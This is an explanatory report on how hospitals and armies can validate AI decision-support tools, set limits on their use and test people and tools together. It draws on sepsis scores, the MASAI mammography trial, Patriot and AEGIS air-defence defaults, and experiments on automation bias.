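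Thailand kept using the tool. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a study, completed in March 2020, of 7,651 patients in the national screening programme. The tool was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, with a specialist checking every image. It could evidently read a photograph of decent quality. The clinics had trouble taking such photographs, sending them and finding another appointment for patients whose photographs the tool rejected.

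### Why most alerts can be false even when the tool is accurate

Suppose a hospital runs a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 cases. The share of its alerts that are correct depends on the base rate.

| | 1% have the condition | 10% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 1,000 |
| True alerts | 90 | 900 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 100 |
| False alerts | 990 | 900 |
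| All alerts | 1,080 | 1,800 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 8% | 50% |

The general formula is

share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Although the tool is equally accurate in both columns, a nurse might well start ignoring every alert after a few weeks at the 1% base rate, where 11 out of 12 alerts are false. At 10%, half of the alerts identify a patient with the condition, so she has good reason to keep responding.

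Some evidence from interviews and commentary suggests that nurses tire of alerts. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed 15 nurses and doctors at two Australian hospitals, and alert fatigue came up often. One of the hospitals had about 150,000 deterioration alerts a year for 116,000 admissions. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* describes the same fatigue with sepsis alerts. Neither source measured how quickly people stop responding as the share of true alerts falls.

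Ignoring an alert that is 8% likely to be true can still be a mistake. If the patient's chance of having the condition was 1% beforehand, it is 8% after an alert and about 0.1% without one. An 8% chance may justify a two-minute look at the patient but not a course of antibiotics. A hospital with a low base rate should therefore pair the alert with a quick response and tell nurses that most alerts will be false.

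The results from Wong and colleagues show this effect. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the new sepsis score had an AUROC of 0.92 and a specificity of 96%. At Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), both were lower, at 0.85 and 88%. Yet only 20% of flagged patients had sepsis at MetroHealth, compared with 26% at OHSU, because sepsis was more than three times as common among OHSU's patients.

A hospital also has to ask what a supplier is counting. The 26% at OHSU is the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis at some point in their stay. But the score updates every 15 minutes, and if each reading above the threshold counts as an alert, staff would have to handle about 60 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number considerably but doesn't make an individual alert more likely to be correct.

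### How to check a tool locally

The easiest check is to run the tool on stored records and compare its output with what happened to the patients. This can quickly rule out a bad tool, but a good result may overstate how accurate the tool will be in use. For example, a stored record can include a blood result that reached the ward hours after the decision, and old records may not reflect how staff work now. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* therefore reports tests of this patient deterioration score on past admissions to 21 hospitals and then on new admissions to the same hospitals.

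After the replay, the hospital should run the tool silently, so that it scores current patients but nobody treating them sees the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues did this with Epic's second sepsis score at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). They first trained it on about 250,000 local visits, then stored its scores for 198,494 later visits.

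Testing silently, with alerts hidden from clinicians, matters because visible alerts can affect which patients are counted as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor has ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a false alert that prompts those orders can become an official case. Wong and colleagues tested the new score after it had gone live and accept that this may have inflated its measured accuracy, although sepsis rates at the four sites did not rise. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

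The hospital should also choose its definition of the outcome before it looks at the results, so that it can't pick the one that makes the tool look most accurate. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients and got 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively.

A hospital should check a tool's accuracy in the setting where it plans to use it, because an overall figure can hide poor performance there. The AUROC of 0.89 came from a group in which about two thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and those patients are fairly easy to rank below seriously ill ones. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

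Dutta and colleagues found only small differences by sex, race and ethnicity, but some groups were too small for a firm conclusion. The two smallest hospitals together had 102 sepsis cases in more than five months, so a small hospital checking the tool may need to wait a long time or pool its results with those of similar hospitals.

To test calibration, the hospital groups patients by score and counts how many in each group had the condition. Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk at Mass General Brigham. Fewer than half of the patients above the threshold had sepsis, however high the researchers set it. A nurse who read the score as a percentage risk would rely on it too much.

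Thresholds don't transfer between hospitals either. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis.

The last comparison is between the tool and the simple rule already in use. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six deterioration scores across 362,926 hospital stays. NEWS, which a nurse can work out by hand from the vital signs, did better than two of the three AI scores, including Epic's, which had closely matched its supplier's claims. The third AI score, eCART, did better than NEWS. At the high-risk threshold, the typical warning time was one hour with Epic's score, eight with NEWS and 11 with eCART. An AI score can therefore be worth buying, but a hospital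 that checks only whether it matches the supplier's figure could end up with a worse score than the one it already uses. The hospital will also have to repeat these checks, since a tool's accuracy can decline after it is introduced.

### A score that reads nurses' charting

A worried nurse takes extra readings, checks on the patient at odd hours and writes more comments, often before the vital signs change. Doctors rarely notice this pattern in the record. CONCERN, a deterioration score from researchers at Columbia University and their partners, uses the pattern to estimate how worried the nurses are. It shows the whole team a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name and updates it every hour. It was the only one of the 12 scores examined by van der Vegt and colleagues that relied entirely on data nurses record.

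In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units in four US hospitals to see the icon or carry on as usual for a year. There were 181 deaths in 33,024 stays with the icon (0.55%) and 265 in 27,869 stays without it (0.95%). After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors, the risk of death was 36% lower with the icon (95% interval 22% to 47%). Stays averaged 158 hours with the icon and 173 without it.

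Unplanned moves to intensive care rose by 25%. The researchers think that staff were moving patients earlier, while there was still time to help them. If so, a hospital that used these transfers alone as a stand-in for harm would have wrongly concluded that CONCERN harmed patients.

These are very good results for a coloured icon, but they call for some caution. The trial counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so it left out people who died after an unplanned move to intensive care, and the CONCERN units had more of these moves. The uncounted deaths could account for the whole benefit only if nearly all of the extra patients moved had later died, which seems unlikely, but a count of all deaths would be more convincing. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* suggests that other improvement work at the hospitals may have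 contributed to the benefit. Randomisation makes that less of a worry, since a hospital-wide campaign would have reached both groups of units.

The bigger question for another hospital is whether its nurses chart in the same way. The developers trained the model at one health system and tested it at the other before the trial, so it had already held up in one new setting. But *A Holistic Nursing Surveillance Decision Support System for Postoperative Pulmonary Complications* warns that such data may partly reflect how staff keep records rather than how patients are. Where nurses chart on a fixed schedule, their charting might give the model little information, and on a badly understaffed night a lack of notes could look like a lack of concern. The score is also unlikely to catch what the nurse has missed, so its main use is probably to get her concerns to a doctor sooner.

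### When the event is rare and someone is lying

An army may never have fought the enemy whose actions its planners want to predict, whereas a large hospital sees sepsis every week. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, warns in a review of decision support for military commanders that combat data are scarce, and that deception and sensor placement can distort what data exist.

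Suppose a tool counts vehicles in satellite images and estimates each night whether an enemy brigade will attack. There are few past attacks to test it on. If the army runs the tool for a year without attacks and doesn't show commanders its estimates, it will learn how often the tool gives false warnings but not whether the tool would catch a real attack. Nobody knows the base rate of attacks, so the army can't work out what share of the warnings would be true.

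The base-rate calculation treats sensitivity as fixed. That simplification is tolerable for sepsis, but an enemy can deliberately lower the sensitivity of a tool that warns of attacks. A general who learns that the tool counts vehicles can hide them before a real attack and put decoys somewhere else. The tool might then have an excellent record on ordinary nights and still miss the attack. Exercises can expose some of these weaknesses, but the officers who play the enemy may not think of the tricks a real enemy would use.

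CSET distinguishes military predictions that rest on physical laws, which are much easier to check, from those that depend on human behaviour. An army can time its own convoys to check whether a tool predicts their arrival accurately. It has no comparable way to test a prediction of what an enemy commander will decide, so an accuracy percentage attached to such a prediction deserves little trust. Where combat data are this scarce, CSET suggests that traditional intelligence work may be more valuable, because analysts can understand the context better.

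## Setting the limits of use

An army might let planners use a tool to time convoys but not to predict what an enemy commander will do. A hospital might let nurses use a deterioration score on adult wards but not on the maternity ward, where nobody has checked it. Someone has to write these limits down, because a nurse on the night shift was probably not at the meeting where managers set them. A statement of limits for a deterioration score might look like this:

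| What to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| The question the tool may answer | Does this patient need a doctor in the next 30 minutes? Staff may not use the score to decide who goes home. |
| Cases and conditions excluded | Children, pregnant patients, and anyone whose last vital signs are more than four hours old |
| Who may use it | Nurses who have completed the hospital's training on the score |
| What happens when it abstains or fails | The screen shows "no score", and nurses work out NEWS by hand |
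| Who can suspend it | The senior nurse on duty for one ward, and a named manager for the whole hospital |

When a score works well, staff are tempted to use it for other questions. For example, a doctor might take a low score as a reason to discharge a patient. But the hospital tested the score on patients who stayed on a ward with nurses watching them, so it is little help in predicting how the patient will manage at home.

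Planning for failures needs just as much thought. If the software stops and the screen still shows the last reading, a nurse may be reassured by an old low score. The fallback can also burden patients, as it did in the Thai eye clinics when the tool rejected their photographs. Whoever can suspend the tool has to be reachable at night and free to act before anyone has proved it faulty.

### Why a general-purpose LLM is harder to limit

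The design of a single-purpose classifier sets many of the limits on its use. Software that reads mammograms takes in a mammogram and produces a score, so a radiologist can't ask it about a drug dose. An LLM, however, will answer almost any question in the same fluent prose, whether or not anyone has tested it on that kind of question.

In their CSET review *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) warn that chatbots can seem capable of everything even when they are not. They describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle. An officer who gets good answers when identifying enemy units has no warning when he moves on to a task that nobody has tested. The review recommends that armies issue clear guidelines and build restrictions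 into the software.

It is also harder to say who may use an LLM. In one of the review's examples, a trained intelligence officer can safely use an LLM to summarise reports because he can spot what the summary has left out, but a senior commander without that background can't. The statement therefore has to specify which people may use the LLM for which tasks. A hospital also can't rely on an LLM to flag when human help is needed, since the one that Xu and colleagues tested was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

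It is less clear that open-ended tasks are themselves the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews randomised trials in which AI helped doctors with narrow detection tasks, and one trial of open-ended diagnosis in which it did not. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This was a single trial, with written cases and an LLM from 2023. The 92% also suggests that the problem was how the doctors used GPT-4 rather than its ability.

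A hospital can avoid much of the difficulty by narrowing the LLM's task. It could have the LLM read each patient's notes and answer one fixed question, such as whether anyone has recorded new confusion in the last 12 hours, instead of giving nurses a chat window. The hospital could then test the LLM much as it would test a classifier. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a later CSET paper, also favours narrow roles, such as preparing versions of documents that an army can release to its allies. The drawback is that a puzzled doctor can no longer ask the open question that might have helped.

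### When the tool should decide alone

To set a deferral rule, the hospital has to put a cost on mistakes and on its staff's time. Suppose a user is right 80% of the time, each decision she makes costs 10 units of effort, and an error costs 100 units, whoever makes it. If she decides, the expected cost is

10 + 0.20 × 100 = 30

If the tool decides alone and has a chance p of being right, the expected cost is

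(1 − p) × 100

This is below 30 when p is above 0.70, so the tool should decide alone only when its calibrated chance of being right exceeds 0.70. It can decide alone even when it is somewhat less accurate than the user, because that saves her the effort.

If an error costs 1,000 units, the user's expected cost rises to 10 + 200 = 210, and the threshold rises to 0.79. In general,

threshold = user's accuracy − (cost of the user's effort / cost of an error)

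The more an error costs, the less the user's effort matters and the closer the threshold gets to her own accuracy. The tool's confidence must be calibrated for the threshold to work. A tool that reports 75% confidence but is right only 60% of the time would decide cases at an expected cost of 40 when the user could have decided them for 30.

The rule is flawed because the user's 80% is an average over all cases, and the cases a tool defers are often harder. Suppose 60 cases in 100 are easy and she gets 90% of them right, while the other 40 are hard and she gets 65% right, which still averages 80%. On the hard cases, the threshold should be 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55. If the tool has a 60% chance of being right about a hard case, the 0.70 rule sends the case to her at an expected cost of 45, compared with 40 if the tool decided it. On the easy cases, the threshold should be 0.80, but the rule would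 let the tool decide a case it has a 75% chance of getting right, although she would probably do better.

Cases that are hard for the tool aren't always hard for the user. A risk score may be unavailable because a blood result is missing, while the nurse can see at a glance that the patient is very ill. A hospital therefore has to measure how well its users do on the cases the tool would defer to them. If the users and the tool both do badly on these cases, it may be better to ask a second person or order another test.

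### The MASAI trial

The tool's output can also determine how many people review a case, which is a milder form of deferral. In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), run in the Swedish national programme, used software called Transpara to give each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. The radiologists made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

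*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that set good limits on its use of AI. The software could score examinations and mark suspicious areas, but it could not recall or clear a woman by itself. It analysed images from only one type of mammography machine. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. If the software failed to analyse an examination, the radiologists went back to standard double reading. The researchers could halt the trial if screening with AI found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the 5 they expected from two readers. They also monitored the recall rate, because a drop could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers.

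The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload figures, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

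| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if it raised this rate by no more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because the whole interval was below the 20% limit, AI-supported screening was "non-inferior", but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

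Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. The researchers did not measure the time this saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated that, at 50 examinations an hour, the readings avoided among the first 80,000 women would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months.

Some of the rise in sensitivity may not benefit patients. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group (338 against 262), but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so, chance aside, most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have come to light within two years. Finding them early helps if they would later have become dangerous, but leads to needless treatment if they would never have caused harm. Measured sensitivity rises in both cases. Hernström and colleagues found, reassuringly, that the extra invasive cancers were mainly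 small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. However, Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Sorting also changed how common cancer was in the examinations radiologists read. Among the first 80,000 women, there were 72.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations sent to two readers and 1.0 per 1,000 sent to one. A radiologist's accuracy in ordinary screening, with about five cancers per 1,000, is therefore a poor guide to her accuracy in either group. The researchers hoped to benefit from this difference by showing radiologists the scores. They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers among high-scoring examinations and raise fewer false alarms among low-scoring ones. False positives did not increase overall, but Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists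 could come to over-rely on the software.

Radiologists in the AI group had the sorting, the visible scores and the marks, so the trial cannot separate the effects of each. A hospital that bought only the sorting could not assume it would get the same result. The researchers also did not run the software on the control group's images during the trial, so the results do not show how many of the cancers missed by two readers the software would have flagged.

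All the reading in MASAI took place at one centre, with 16 mostly experienced radiologists. Results from other countries are encouraging, but those studies did not randomise women. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI, while in Germany it was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. MASAI is still very good evidence that a hospital can save a great deal of work by using an AI tool for a limited task, without missing more cancers.

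### Limits that change with conditions

A screening unit can keep the same limits on a tool's use for years because it sees similar images from the same machines every day, but a commander's circumstances can change in an afternoon. The CSET framework of April 2025 therefore lists three things for commanders to consider: the tool's scope, its data, and how people and the tool work together.

Scope covers what the tool is for and where its developers have tested it. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software trained on satellite images of Houston to recognise flooded buildings, which might fail in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The questions about data are whether the training data support the tool's conclusions, and how people collect and update the data. The framework also covers what users and the tool can do together as a single system, given the users'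 biases and the pressure on them to decide faster with fewer staff.

Some questions are out of scope for any tool. Someone who has flipped a coin thousands of times knows that it lands heads half the time but can't say how it will land next. A commander who asks what the enemy will do next has a similar problem. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the framework, suggests a helpful change of wording. A tool could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs, instead of announcing a 90% chance of an uprising. The officer can then ask whether the current case is like the past ones.

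CSET advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their staff may use a tool, and to end its use when conditions change. One example is the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, which defends ships at short range. It can fire by itself, but crews turn on that setting only under strict conditions. CSET also recommends qualified operators, regular certification of units, and an officer in each unit who records incidents. This advice is sensible, but no trial comparable to MASAI supports it.

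Commanders can't rely on existing policy alone to set these limits. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover tools that analyse intelligence or recommend targets. Limits can also loosen under pressure. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* cites reports that Israeli forces checked the output of their targeting tools extensively before October 2023 but stopped reviewing targets one by one afterwards.

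### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS are very similar air defence systems that can track aircraft and missiles, classify them as friendly or hostile, and fire. A crew can set either system to wait for a person's approval or to fire unless a person stops it. Kahn and colleagues show that the Army and the Navy chose opposite defaults.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with Patriot as an engineering psychologist. He reports that the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted its firing logic from a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. The Army came away confident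 in the mode, and by 2002 official guidance made it the default.

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders put launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone made them ready. But they left the system in automatic mode, so this safeguard depended on everyone remembering that it could fire on its own once the launchers were ready. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. A launcher fired at once, and the missile hit the F-18.

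The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The ban stopped the accidents, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to ask permission, so in Hawley's view it also took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. Anyone who suspends a tool also has to decide what will do its job.

The Navy gave human judgment priority over automation. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from enemy might be faulty. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending.

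The Patriot crews accepted wrong output and the AEGIS crew failed to act on correct output, but two cases 15 years apart, with different threats, can't show which default is safer. The setting was also not the only cause of these errors. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot waited for approval and a person gave it. Army training had emphasised rote drills over judgement, and Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

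The default determines what happens when nobody acts. If a high deterioration score triggers a call to the doctor unless the nurse cancels it, the call will usually go through on a busy night. If the nurse has to make the call herself, the decision rests on her judgement, but she may miss a warning because she didn't look at the screen. Because a missed collapse is much worse than an unnecessary call, the hospital should probably let the call go through by default.

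### Extending a tool to new uses

When a tool succeeds in one job, people face pressure to use it in others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022, 20 people in a US Army corps used a tool called Maven Smart System to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. They propose similar tools for resupplying artillery with ammunition and for planning air missions, which now takes 72 hours. They estimate that a tool could cut one stage of that planning, matching aircraft to targets, from 12 to 18 hours down to a few hours, including human review. Nobody has yet built the complete tools they describe.

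Planning deliveries suits a tool better than predicting an enemy's decisions, and parcel companies already use software to plan theirs. The main obstacle to the army doing the same is that its data about itself sit in separate units' spreadsheets. For example, a tool might find two aircraft and two pilots for a mission but have no data on whether the pilots are qualified to fire the missile the mission requires. Until the tool has that information, its statement of limits should require someone to ask the squadron.

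Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also worry that officers will stop cross-checking information because they assume the tool has done it, and that leaders will cut staff too far. Staff cuts can make a statement of limits ineffective even if its wording stays the same. If Maven fails, 20 people can't do the work of 2,000. Similarly, a breast screening unit that let nearly half of its radiologists go couldn't return to double reading if its software stopped working.

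## Testing users and tool together, including when the tool is wrong

A hospital can test a score that predicts patient deterioration on its own records, document the limits of its use, and still not know whether its nurses will make better decisions with it. That depends partly on how often nurses take the score's advice when it would correct them, and how often they keep a correct answer that it contradicts, neither of which the hospital can measure by running the software on stored records.

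A more accurate tool can even make the team worse. In the earlier example with 100 patients, A was 0.6, B was 0.5 and the team got 82 right. Suppose the supplier releases a version that is right about 88 patients instead of 85. Nurse and score are now both right about 67, only the score about 21, only the nurse about 8, and neither about 4. If the remaining errors look more convincing, so that B falls to 0.1, the team gets

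67 + 21 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.1 = 80.4

People may also check a tool's output less when the tool is better. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a visibly imperfect AI spent more time on each application, verified the AI's claims and learned its weaknesses. Recruiters with a better AI worked faster and relied on it more. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* advises firms to evaluate the team as well as the model, because the most accurate model may not be the best one for the people who use it.

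### The Ohio State experiment

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, have tested people and tools together since 2020. Hospitals have a good model in their 2025 study, which they describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive care patients and rate their concern about each one from 0 to 10. All participants saw the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the tool's predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, its annotations of the relevant data, both, or neither.

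The predictions ranged from very accurate to badly misleading, and the researchers reported results across that range instead of a single average. Participants did 53 to 67% better than without the tool when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

These percentages measure how well the ratings separated emergencies from other patients, compared with the same participants' ratings without the tool. They don't count wrong decisions, so a loss can reach 120%. Suppose that unaided participants give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8. A 100% loss closes it, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. A 120% loss turns it into −0.6, meaning that participants worry slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

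A misleading prediction wiped out the participants' advantage on some patients whom they judged easily without the tool but the tool struggled with. Separate tests of the nurses and the tool would have suggested a promising team, because neither was better on every patient and each might have covered for the other. Annotations did little to prevent the harm from misleading predictions, even when the data they highlighted didn't support the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said that it swept everything else away. A plainer display might have done less harm, and a hospital would want to find that out before buying the tool.

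The study's result is more trustworthy in direction than in size. The study is large for its kind, since most of the group's earlier tests had 20 to 30 participants, but it used only ten patients. The result for the most misleading predictions therefore depends on very few cases, however many people rated them, and another set of patients could produce a figure well away from 120%. Most participants were also undergraduates, and they rated their concern on a screen without having to wake a doctor.

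### Building a joint test

Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) sets two minimum requirements: testing people and AI together, and doing so across the full range of the AI's performance. A hospital applying them still has many decisions to make.

The participants should be the nurses who will use the score, including new and temporary staff, not just the enthusiasts who helped choose it. The cases should be past patients from the same hospital whose outcomes are known. If the hospital has already run the score without showing it to staff, it will have real errors to use in the test. These are better than invented errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than the ones the score actually makes.

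Each nurse should judge patients both with and without the score. She can see different patients in each condition or judge the same patients twice, several weeks apart. Half of the nurses should start with the score and half without it, so that improvement from practice isn't mistaken for an effect of the score.

The test also needs many more wrong recommendations than would occur in an ordinary week. If nurses resist five wrong recommendations out of ten, the 95% interval for B runs from about 0.19 to 0.81, so they might catch few of the score's errors or most of them. If they resist 50 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 0.40 to 0.60. Those 100 judgements have to cover many different errors, because if 100 nurses judged the same patient, the hospital would mostly learn how nurses respond to that one case.

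The hospital then has to choose what to measure. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that evaluations based on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to show when a clinical tool is useful. A deterioration score estimates one patient's risk, but a nurse on a busy night has to decide whom to see first. So the test could present six patients at once and have her choose the order in which to see them. A and B would still help explain a bad result, but the order in which she sees patients is what affects them.

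### What wrong advice does

The best-known experiment with deliberately wrong advice is from 2023. According to Sánchez, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, to make the system seem credible, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

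| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right. The experiment did not test radiologists without advice, so the gap between the two columns combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

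In a smaller experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The lack of a prompt on these images seems to have reassured the readers. A hospital's test should therefore include deteriorating patients who received low scores.

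Qazi and colleagues tested wrong advice from an LLM in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o available. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

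These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the group offered wrong advice must have scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the control group. Using ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger still. But the trial had no unaided group either, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not whether these physicians would have done better with no advice.

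In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes that a working tool made on its own. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with the tool's estimates on the screen. The developers had trained the tool on only one of the three image collections in the study, and it was highly accurate on about half of the images. With the tool, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

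A common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also counted how often the tool moved an expert's estimate across that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), an expert who had placed the sample on the correct side of the threshold unaided placed it on the wrong side with the tool. In 29, the tool corrected an expert who had been wrong. The tool therefore did slightly more harm than good by this measure, which a laboratory that looked only at the average error would have missed. The countdown did not make these reversals more frequent, but it raised the mean error of the resulting estimates from 19.4 to 27.8 points.

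Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the tool, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. A group that repeated the task without the tool would have shown how many reversals to expect from this variation alone.

Wrong advice did much less damage in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial that also relied on the tool's natural errors. In 5,264 assisted readings, pathologists corrected a wrong unaided diagnosis 477 times. Their final diagnosis matched a wrong answer from the tool 93 times, but in 81 of those cases they had also been wrong unaided. In the other 12, they gave up a correct diagnosis for the tool's wrong one. The results probably differ from those of the tumour-cell study largely because the two tools differed in quality on the images tested, so a hospital can't assume that either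 result will apply to its own tool and images.

### Learning from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether people notice that an AI is wrong when patients' outcomes contradict it. The 223 participants, who said they worked as doctors, decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. They saw that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as hardly sensitive, and after each decision they learned whether the patient had recovered. The AI's labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

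In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" but only 56% of the others. At those recovery rates, the lower treatment rate meant about five fewer recoveries among the 30 patients with the low label. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug. The 118 doctors still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 out of 100, although the correct rating was zero.

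Following the labels also affected what the doctors saw. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and could expect about 16 of them to recover. She left six or seven untreated, of whom four or five would recover. The recovery rate was the same with or without treatment, but she saw far more recoveries among treated patients and could easily have credited the drug. Vinas and colleagues found that doctors who gave more doses tended to rate the useless drug more highly. A hospital therefore shouldn't count on its nurses to discover a faulty score by using it.

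### Bias or reasonable trust

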